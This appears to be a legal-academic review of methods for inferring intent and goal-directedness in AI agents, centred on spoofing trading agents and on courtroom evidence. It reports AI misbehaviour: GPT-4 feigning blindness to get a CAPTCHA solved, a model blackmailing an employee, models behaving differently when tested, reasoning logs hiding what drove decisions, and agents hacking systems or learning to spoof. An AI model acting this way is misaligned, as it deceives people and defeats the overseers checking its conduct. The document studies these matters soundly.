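To find out whether someone acts for the sake of a result, we can ask what she would do if it were sure to happen anyway. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She would stop if they were sure to grow without her, so she waters them intending to make them grow. Their definition refines one that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*.

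Both definitions need a causal model, which is a list of variables and of how each affects the others. They also need the agent's probabilities and its utility function, a number for how much it values each way things could turn out. An agent follows a policy π, a rule that fixes what it does in each situation. It intends a set of outcomes *Y* if there is some alternative policy π′ for which

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π′, with *Y* as it would be under π],

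and if no smaller set of outcomes would do. The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is what it would expect from doing something else while still getting *Y*. If the right side is at least as large, the agent had no reason to prefer π to π′ apart from *Y*.

In another example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurer pays $10,000 and the garage was worth $3,000, so Bob gains $7,000 by burning it and nothing by leaving it alone. If the insurer were sure to pay anyway, he would gain $10,000 by leaving the garage alone, more than he gains from the fire. He therefore intends to collect the insurance. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain nothing by leaving the garage alone, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

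The requirement about smaller sets deals with people who act for several reasons. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. If Louis wants both of them dead, and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb, he would still plant it if one of them were sure to die anyway. A test that considered each death separately would therefore imply that he intends neither. The definition avoids this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would stop him from planting the bomb if they were sure to happen anyway, which here contains both deaths. If he cares only about Rufus, the set contains only Rufus's death, and Sibella's is a side effect.

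Ward and colleagues changed Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition because it can imply that an agent intends an outcome when it happens by luck but not when the agent causes it. They describe a recommendation algorithm that earns a reward while its user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm but not one it can cause. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only when he falls asleep, whereas under the newer one it intends this only when its choice of content causes him to keep watching.

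Whether someone intends an outcome can depend on which alternatives are considered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or not worked at all. He intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is not working. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have had the money either way.

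What an agent intends can also depend on how finely the model divides up events. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting a man will stop it before it reaches five others. The bystander intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intends to kill him if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which model is right.

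### Definitions taken from criminal law

Ashton bases a definition of intent on case law instead of philosophy or psychology, partly so that programmers who rely on it have some chance of matching what a court would decide. Under this definition, an agent directly intends a result if it had a choice of actions, could observe or infer the result, foresaw by its own estimate that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The aim can be explicit, or it can be implicit if the agent passed over some action that it thought less likely to cause the result. The implicit version covers a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head and denies wanting to hurt them. Read literally, it also covers every driver who could have avoided the risk of a crash by staying at home, so a court would probably need to narrow it.

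An agent also intends any necessary step towards a result it intends. Ashton takes this from a 1960 English case about a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. He still intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing corruption. The counterfactual test gives the same answer, since he would not have paid if the mayor would certainly have acted corruptly without the money.

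The two approaches treat side effects differently. Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car, and in criminal law that knowledge may be enough to establish intent. Ashton therefore adds oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if the agent estimates that the effect is almost certain to follow from its action or from the result it aims for.

The last few words matter when a plan may fail. Suppose the man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance has a bomb with only a 10% chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths are not virtually certain when he plants it, but they are if the bomb works as he intends, so he obliquely intends their deaths. This remains true if the bomb turns out to be a dud, or if undercover police sold him a fake, because intent depends on what he believed when he acted. Under the counterfactual definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the bomber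 would not have intended any deaths. In a companion paper, Ashton added oblique intent to those definitions.

Ashton's definition of *ulterior* intent, the intent to do something later, fits spoofing best. An agent has ulterior intent to bring about a result if it can foresee a situation in which it would intentionally do so, and is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. A spoofer must already intend to cancel an order when he places it. That commitment is hard to prove in a person, but if an agent's policy no longer changes, one can look up what it will do when an order starts to fill.

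### Testing intent from behaviour

Most of these definitions depend on what the agent believes, which is hard to determine from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that uses only behaviour. A researcher makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If so, the agent intended that outcome under this definition. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the belief-based one if the agent always chooses the best policy, whatever the researcher changes, and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly, and without them the test attributes intent far too readily. Even a thermostat would pass, since it stops heating a room that is already warm.

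The test has been applied to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was placed directly in front of it, it still carried on to the right-hand end, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with the coin in many different places, no longer went to the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

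Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin, so under the test, its first answer was intended to get him medical help. In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting at yellow fruit once the user said "banana", but kept hinting when the user said "apple". When it learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", so it intended the means as well as the end.

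In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain, the test implies that it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named them, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have understood all along, and the extra sentence led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. Such results are hard to interpret because adding a sentence to a prompt can change more than the one outcome the researcher wanted to fix. These cases are also single conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't establish how often it gives the right answer.

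### Would the trading agent still place its large orders?

None of these works applies its test to a trading agent that spoofs, but doing so is fairly simple. Suppose the agent places a large buy order, which it later cancels, and the order raises the price enough to earn it $100 on shares it already holds, less $1 in charges. Without the order, it earns nothing. If the price were sure to rise anyway, the agent would skip the order and earn $100 instead of $99, so it intends to raise the price.

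Whether the agent intends the order to go unfilled depends on the alternative used for comparison. The useful alternative is placing the order and leaving it there, which would earn the same $100 but risk a large loss if someone sold to the agent. Comparing with doing nothing doesn't help, because an order that is never placed can't be filled either. If the order were sure to stay unfilled anyway, the agent could skip the effort of cancelling it, so it cancels to avoid a trade.

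A blunter version of the test is to reverse the question and predict what the agent would do if its large orders were sure to fill. Someone who wants to buy would be pleased, but the spoofing agent would lose money on every such order, as Byrd's agent occasionally did by accident, and would stop placing them. The table lists the expected behaviour after this change and two others.

| Change to the market | Trader who wants to buy | Spoofing agent |
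|---|---|---|
| Large orders are sure to fill | Keeps placing them | Stops placing them |
| The price is sure to rise anyway | Keeps placing them, to buy before the rise | Stops placing them and waits to sell |
| Large orders can never fill, even if left standing | Stops placing them | Keeps placing them but has no need to cancel |

The last change probably best separates the two. Honest high-frequency traders also cancel most of their orders, and many of them would place fewer if every order were sure to fill. But they have no reason to place orders that can never trade. A researcher could make all three changes in a simulator like Byrd's, though not on a real exchange.

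If the agent is a language model, the researcher could use its instructions to describe the change, with the same risk as in the C-4 case. A sentence about orders that never fill might make the model associate the orders with the law against spoofing and stop placing them for that reason.

### Can an agent intend something without planning it?

Byrd's agent raises another difficulty for the behavioural test because it worked from a table of estimated rewards. If nobody updates the table, the agent will keep placing large orders even after they start to fill, and the test will imply that it intends nothing. If the agent can keep learning, it will eventually stop. So the test may work only if it treats the agent and its training as a single system.

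Model-free reinforcement learning agents discover by trial and error which actions earn reward, without building a model of the world. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that these agents can still act intentionally, and compare them to what psychologists call System 1, the fast and intuitive side of human thinking. Philosophers often count people's habitual actions as intentional, even when they are done without deliberation. The law does not always require deliberation either. Provocation could sometimes reduce the guilt of a killer who reasonably lost his self-control, but it did not clear him.

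Ashton and Franklin rely on the legal scholar Antony Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require a plan. A learning agent's reward could stand in for the desire, but it is harder to say what stands in for the belief in an agent like Byrd's.

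The comparison with habit also has a weak point. Ashton and Franklin cite the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual action is intentional only if the person is conscious of the intention or consciously formed it in the past. A table of rewards meets neither condition. The argument does show that intent doesn't require planning, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that Byrd's agent had intent.

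### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a number, whereas the definitions so far give a yes or no for a particular result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases MEG on Dennett's intentional stance. If the best way to predict a system is to assume that it wants something, then the system is goal-directed to the degree that this assumption improves predictions over random guessing.

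To calculate the score, one picks a goal and builds a series of models of how an agent with that goal might behave. Each model assumes a certain level of success and is otherwise as random as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" means. One then finds the model that best predicts what the system really does:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log₂ *m*(*d*) − log₂ (1/*n*) ) ].

*d* is the system's choice at each decision, *n* is the number of options it had, and *m*(*d*) is the probability the model gave to that choice. The sum runs over all decisions, E averages over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum is over the models.

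MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. It sees where the cheese is and goes one way or the other. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts this with certainty and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts 80%, and the score is

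0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits.

If it gets there half the time, no model does better than guessing, and it scores 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.69, 0.19 and 0.)

The score can be interpreted as evidence. Each bit doubles the odds that the mouse is after the cheese rather than wandering at random, so ten decisions worth one bit each multiply the odds by 1,024. A jury reasons similarly when it becomes suspicious of a shopper who has repeatedly left without paying and claims to have forgotten each time.

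A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable and just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give such behaviour a negative score, and for spoofing this would be necessary. If an agent cancels its large orders 95% of the times that they start to fill and leaves them the other 5%, it scores about 0.71 bits per decision for the goal of avoiding trades, but without a sign it would score the same for the goal of making them.

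MEG does not change when the same goal is measured in different units, and it is zero for any goal the system cannot affect. If the goal is unknown, one can search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. This could help when an observer suspects that a system is trying to influence something but is unsure in which direction.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the agent's score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. The score for reaching the target fell, because more policies could now succeed by luck. But the score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best fitted the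 agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better.

The result with the larger target suggests that profit in a rising market would be weak evidence that the trading agent was pursuing anything in particular, because many strategies make money in such a market. A narrower goal, such as raising the price just before it sells, might predict its orders much better. But calculating the score requires running other policies in the same market, so a regulator with only the order records could not do it.

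### Goal-directedness relative to ability

A weak chess player who tries as hard as she can will get a low score from MEG, because she often fails to make the moves that would help her win. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

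GD = (*A* − *B*) / (*C* − *B*),

where *A* is the agent's actual average performance, *B* is the performance of an agent that acts at random, and *C* is what the agent could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full effort, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

For example, suppose that a model has four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Random pairs average 15 cm and the best pairs average 17 cm. If the model's skill at measuring implies that it could average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.35 cm, it scores 1.35/1.8 = 0.75. A clumsier model that could manage only 16 cm, and does, scores 1 although its towers are shorter. (The performance figures are invented to illustrate the formula.)

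To estimate *C*, Everitt and colleagues broke each task into smaller ones, tested the models on those separately, and simulated how well each model would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in the separate test. They used Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks that a model can measure, pick up and stack by typing commands.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
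|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure blocks with an unreliable ruler and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite moves that go wrong and distracting passages from Wikipedia | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
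| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model ran every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was also close to full goal-directedness. The top two appeared to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the difference was small enough to be chance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower on Plan and Execute.

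The most common failing was a lack of care. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. For the Gemini models, Everitt and colleagues found that longer conversations alone generally did not explain the decline. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer did not matter made it do worse.

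The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test in which a tower fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that the score measures a lasting trait of a model, though all the tests used blocks. Developers have since replaced all eight models with much more capable ones, so the rankings are mainly useful as a demonstration of the method.

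The score measures effort towards a goal that somebody has already specified, which limits its legal use. A trading agent with a score of 1 for profit is using all its abilities to make money, but the score does not measure whether it does so by spoofing. A lower score may even be legally preferable. When Byrd trained an agent to avoid spoofing, it kept about a third of its profit. If random trading earns nothing and the unrestrained agent's profit is the most it could make, the law-abiding agent scores only about 0.33. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point, that many ethical principles require an agent to be less than fully goal-directed, because making money is good only if it is done without fraud.

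### A classifier for goal-directedness

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) look for a measure that is easier to compute. They generate some policies at random and others by picking a reward at random and finding a policy that earns nearly as much of it as possible. They then train a program, called a classifier, to tell the two groups apart. A policy's goal-directedness is the classifier's probability that it came from the reward-seeking group divided by the probability that it did not. If the first probability is 90%, the score is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

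In small artificial environments with ten states and four actions, the best clue that a policy was reward-seeking was whether it ever chose to stay where it was, which reward-seeking policies did less often. Xu and Rivera also trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, to predict either every word-like unit of a text or only one or ten of them, to roughly imitate frequent and rare rewards. A classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish these copies, even after training on a different set of mathematical problems. The results are preliminary, and recognising how a model was trained does not show what it is trying to do, still less that it intended a particular order to go unfilled.

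### Measuring knowledge and recklessness

All of these methods concern purpose except Ashton's oblique intent, which corresponds roughly to knowledge. Applying oblique intent requires the agent's own estimate of how likely the side effect was. Ashton points out that some algorithms make such estimates explicitly, so a court could read them directly, which it can never do with a person. But a model-free learner may not predict results at all, and Ashton also warns that an algorithm might use false estimates to avoid a finding of intent. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a system knows something if it says so when asked and relies on it in its plans. This could be a way to test language models, but Abbott and Sarch did not turn it into a measure.

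Recklessness is harder to define because it requires a judgement about which risks are acceptable. Ashton points out that no single risk threshold works for every harm, since a one-in-200 chance of a death matters far more than the same chance of a broken window. Small risks also add up when an agent acts often. If each order has a 0.1% chance of disrupting a market, and the chances are independent, an agent that places 1,000 orders has a 63% chance of causing at least one disruption.

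The closest thing to a measure is the degree of blameworthiness that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define alongside intention. An agent's blame for a bad result, compared with a safer alternative, is

max(0, *p* − *p*′) × (*N* − *c*)/*N*,

where *p* is the probability of the result given what the agent did, *p*′ is its probability under the alternative, and *c* is the extra cost of the alternative, or zero if it costs no more. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger *N* makes cost less of an excuse. The agent's overall blame is the highest figure for any alternative. In their example, six people will die unless someone pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them but reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 20%. Someone who does nothing has no blame for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever costs nothing, a blame of 0.8 for the sixth.

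The formula can use the agent's own probabilities or the ones it should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the probabilities the agent should have had for a drunk driver who thinks he is safe, and for a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings. That choice resembles the difference between recklessness and negligence. But the formula has no threshold at which a risk becomes substantial and unjustifiable, and it doesn't account for how serious the harm is. It would need both to serve as a test for recklessness.

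The table matches each method to the mental states in the Model Penal Code. Its last row covers only the works discussed here.

| Method | Purpose | Knowledge | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual tests (Halpern; Ward and colleagues) | Defined; tried on game-playing agents and GPT-4 | No, since side effects do not count | No |
| Direct, means-end and ulterior intent (Ashton) | Defined | No | No |
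| Oblique intent (Ashton) | No | Defined, if the agent estimates probabilities | No |
| Degree of blameworthiness (Halpern) | No | No | Partly: added risk and the cost of avoiding it |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Strength of the evidence for a goal | No | No |
| Capability-relative score (Everitt and colleagues) | Effort towards a given goal | No | No |
| Classifier (Xu and Rivera) | Resemblance to reward-seeking behaviour | No | No |
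| Measure tried on a working system? | Yes, in simple settings | None yet | None yet |

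## Whether behavioural measures could serve as evidence of intent

Researchers have tried their tests of purpose only in simple settings such as video games, block towers and single conversations. Even with better tests, people would disagree about how courts should use them. A court might use a measure to decide liability, so that an agent with a high enough score counts as having acted with intent. Or a judge or jury might weigh the measure along with the other evidence. Most of the criticism applies more strongly to the first use than the second.

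### What the measures assume

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural measures require someone to choose the goal first, and many goals fit the same behaviour. A tennis player who wins easily may have been trying to win, to win by a wide margin or to win quickly. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or anything that relieves its hunger. An experimenter can rule out one of these by swapping the cheese for other food, but other descriptions of the goal always remain.

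The measures also assume a model of the agent's surroundings. The method behind MEG describes a single agent in a world that does not respond to it strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Calculations that allow for this kind of reasoning quickly become too large to carry out. This is a serious problem in spoofing cases, because spoofing is a bluff that works only if other traders react to it.

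They don't think looking inside the system avoids the difficulty, because two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal workings. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights (its internal settings) which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. But sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal, and Xu and Rivera had classified their models by internal activity, not by weights. The experiment shows only that one way of reading goals from a network can fail completely.

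Courts also rely on assumptions when they infer human intent, which is the best reply to the objection that behavioural measures do so. Jurors who convict a shopper of theft assume that she knew the coat was unpaid for, that she wanted it, and that people rarely cut off security tags by accident. They can reach a verdict even though they could describe her goal as stealing, saving money or keeping warm. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that behavioural measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

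This reply is enough to defend the measures as one piece of evidence among several. It is less convincing if a court would decide the case on a score, because jurors' assumptions about people are much better tested. Every juror has forgotten things, wanted things and dealt with other people who did. Nobody has comparable experience of AI agents, and some assumptions that hold for people are false for them. For example, a human who spoofs must know that other traders exist, but Byrd's agent learned to spoof without representing them.

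### Lessons from ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers can go wrong when they badly want to find a mind. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But her trainers were raising her like a child, and they had no estimate of how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later went through recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was sixteen signs long but mostly repeated a request for an orange.

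Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated language. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, models gave wrong answers after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. The fifty-trial experiment by Gervais and Nay has the same weakness.

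They also compare an AI model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is little evidence of what he would do off stage. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a test built around a fictional scenario. It would be of little use in a case about real orders on a real exchange, because a man who robs a bank while pretending to be a gangster still intends to take the money.

The criticism dates from 2025. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026). These incidents make it harder to dismiss harmful behaviour by agents as something that happens only in contrived tests. But the advice about control conditions still applies to anyone who wants to explain *why* an agent did such a thing.

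### From the laboratory to the courtroom

In a spoofing case, the statute determines that the goal to test is cancelling the large orders before they fill, not making a profit. If the expert tries many goals and reports whichever fits best, that goal may fit only by chance. If each of twenty wrong goals has an independent 5% chance of appearing to fit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A court should therefore require experts to name the goal before they run the test.

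Language models can also behave differently when someone rewords their instructions, as GPT-4 did with the recipe for explosives. This matters less if the firm has kept the exact instructions its agent had at the time, because only those are at issue. If they are lost, an expert would have to try many plausible versions and report how much the results varied.

A further problem is that a laboratory test may not predict what happened in the incident. Summerfield and colleagues point out that in a study in which a model blackmailed an employee, the researchers had deliberately left it no other way to reach its goal. Such a result shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it would do so at a trading firm. A test after the event could use the real instructions and market data. However, replaying the data would not show how traders would have reacted to orders that the agent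 did not place on the day, so the expert would need a simulated market with traders who respond.

A general score for goal-directedness also resembles evidence of bad character. American prosecutors usually may not prove that a man stole a coat by showing that he is the kind of person who steals. That rule protects people and may not cover software, but the reason for it still applies, because an agent's tendency to spoof doesn't prove that these particular orders were spoofs.

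The agent may no longer exist by the time of a trial. Six years passed between Coscia's trading and the decision on his appeal, and developers now replace their models within months. An agent that keeps learning can change from day to day. If no copy of the agent that placed the orders survives, an expert can test only a related version. Regulators could solve much of this problem by requiring trading firms to keep a copy of each version, along with its instructions and settings.

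A court would also have to decide how high a score must be to prove intent. Suppose a test flags 95% of agents that spoof and 2% of those that do not. If a regulator runs it on 10,000 agents, of which 100 are spoofing, it will flag 95 spoofers and 198 agents that are not spoofing, so about two-thirds of the flags will be wrong. If investigators test only agents they already suspect, and half of those are spoofing, about 98% of the flags will be right. The same result is therefore much stronger evidence in a focused investigation than in a general sweep, so no fixed score can stand for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

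Firms will train their agents to pass any test that matters. A firm could use a regulator's test in training, as Byrd used the detector, and end up with an agent that spoofs in a way the test misses. An agent might also behave well only when it is being tested. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which models could distinguish test conversations from real ones very reliably. They object to calling this "awareness", but an agent does not need awareness to behave differently in a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did so for years because their software reduced emissions when it detected laboratory conditions.

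Who runs the test therefore matters. The trading firm has the agent and wants it to look innocent, while the prosecutor wants it to look guilty and may not have access to it. An independent laboratory would be better than either, particularly if the scorers did not know which agent was under suspicion. Blind scoring would also have helped in the research on Washoe, the chimpanzee taught sign language.

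### Would a judge admit the evidence?

In American federal courts, a judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert's testimony. The Supreme Court set out the main considerations for this decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), and RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702* lists five of them. The table applies these five to the present measures of purpose.

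| Consideration | How the measures do |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, on toy problems and games, but not on live trading agents |
| Has it been through peer review? | Partly; a leading machine-learning conference published MEG |
| What is its error rate? | Unknown for agents of the kind that would come before a court |
| Do standards control how experts use it? | No; experts choose the goal, the alternatives and the wording |
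| Do specialists accept it? | They disagree, as Rajcic and Søgaard's paper shows |

Since 2023, the party offering an expert has had to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements, as JD Supra explains. An expert who testified that a score proves intent should fail. An expert who only described a simulation and reported that the agent stopped placing large orders once they were sure to fill would have a better chance.

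Judges do not always apply the rules so strictly. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* describes a review of forensic science that found that almost all its disciplines were subjective and had no known error rate, and that experts routinely overstated their conclusions. Courts had admitted the evidence anyway. They could also admit measures of an agent's goals despite similar flaws, especially since a precise number sounds more scientific than an expert's opinion about a bite mark.

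Lay witnesses might also avoid the test. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no American rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. A compliance officer could similarly testify that a chatbot had read the trading agent's logs and concluded that the agent meant to spoof. A proposed federal rule would have applied the standards for experts to such evidence, but the responsible committee decided in 2026 not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version of the rule is more than three years away.

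### Written reasoning

An agent's reasoning log is useful evidence only if it reflects what caused the agent's choice. If it does, it could be better evidence than any score, since it may contain a plain-English explanation of why the agent placed an order. Researchers have tested whether logs meet this condition by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint toward one answer, such as the user's own opinion. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether the hint appears in its log.

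Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with 498 questions. The share of logs in which the model admitted that a hint had influenced it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A similar earlier study, which Young set out to extend, had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are imprecise because they depend on how the logs are classified, and three ways of classifying the same logs gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Summerfield and colleagues add that nobody knows how often a model *should* mention a hint.

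Logs also omit influences in decisions that are more realistic than tests with artificial hints. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models on job, loan and university applications, changing one detail at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application included a sentence saying the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Where this sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion in its log only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other, so a court that read only the logs would have seen two ordinary lending decisions.

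Logs seem to be more reliable when the task is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to do the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that on easy questions they could read the final answer from models' internal activity long before it appeared in the log. On difficult questions, the log more closely tracked changes in the model's internal answer. A complicated scheme to move prices across several markets would therefore be more likely to show up in a log than the simple, repeated decision to cancel an order.

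These findings support the warning from O'Keefe and colleagues that an innocent-looking log proves little. An incriminating log is stronger evidence. It also counts against the firm, even if it misdescribes how the agent reached its decision, because someone at the firm could have read it, and anyone who did was warned.

Courts may not get the full log of a model's reasoning. Using a keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged hints in about 88% of their logs but only 29% of their final answers, so a firm that kept only the answers would lose most of the admissions. According to *Beyond Training (2026)*, OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw text. If a trading firm used an OpenAI model, a court seeking the full log would have to order disclosure from OpenAI as well as the firm.

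### Looking inside the model

Interpretability might reveal what a log leaves out. The result in Boppana and colleagues is promising for spoofing, because the offence depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. If an expert could tell from the agent's internal activity that it planned to cancel an order as it placed it, that would be more direct evidence than anyone had about Coscia. But a plan that depends on how the market moves is much harder to read from internal activity than one of four answers to a quiz question.

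*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such evidence can mislead. The researchers had a model look for security flaws in computer code and trained simple programs, called probes, to detect from the model's internal activity whether its reasoning contained certain steps. The probes were very accurate, but a program that read only the written text did about as well, so the probes might have been detecting the words in that text instead of the computation behind the answer.

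The researchers then blocked the pattern of activity that one probe had found. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they blocked random patterns. The result suggests that the pattern had some influence on the verdict, but it is far from proof of intent. In a second study, models changed their answers when a hint came from an apparent authority. The effect was clear from the answers, but seven different analyses failed to find a compact mechanism responsible for it.

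Investigators may want AI models to read the logs, since a busy agent could produce millions of pages. Li and colleagues tested this by having a panel of three models grade the security analyses against the correct answers. The panel gave the right grade 42% of the time for the main model, which was worse than the 53% it would have scored by marking everything correct. Better models may be more accurate, but a court should ask for the accuracy figures before relying on them. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone relying on a reasoning log or internal evidence state which steps of the argument they tested and which they assumed. Judges could reasonably require the same of expert witnesses.

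### How jurors might see it

Jurors would bring their own ideas about what an AI agent can know or want. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 Americans a story in which "Jarvis" manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Participants attributed about the same knowledge and desire to all three. They also did not treat the robot's knowledge as a figure of speech, since they were no more inclined to put "knew" in quotation marks for the robot than for the human.

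When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the man or the company. Oddly, they also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when heavy rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible.

A more recent study, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), is closer to the trading case. It described an AI system that obtains money by hacking into bank accounts, and varied what its user had asked for. About 160 people rated the AI and the user separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

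| What the user asked for | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| To make money; the AI chose hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Neither; the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 |

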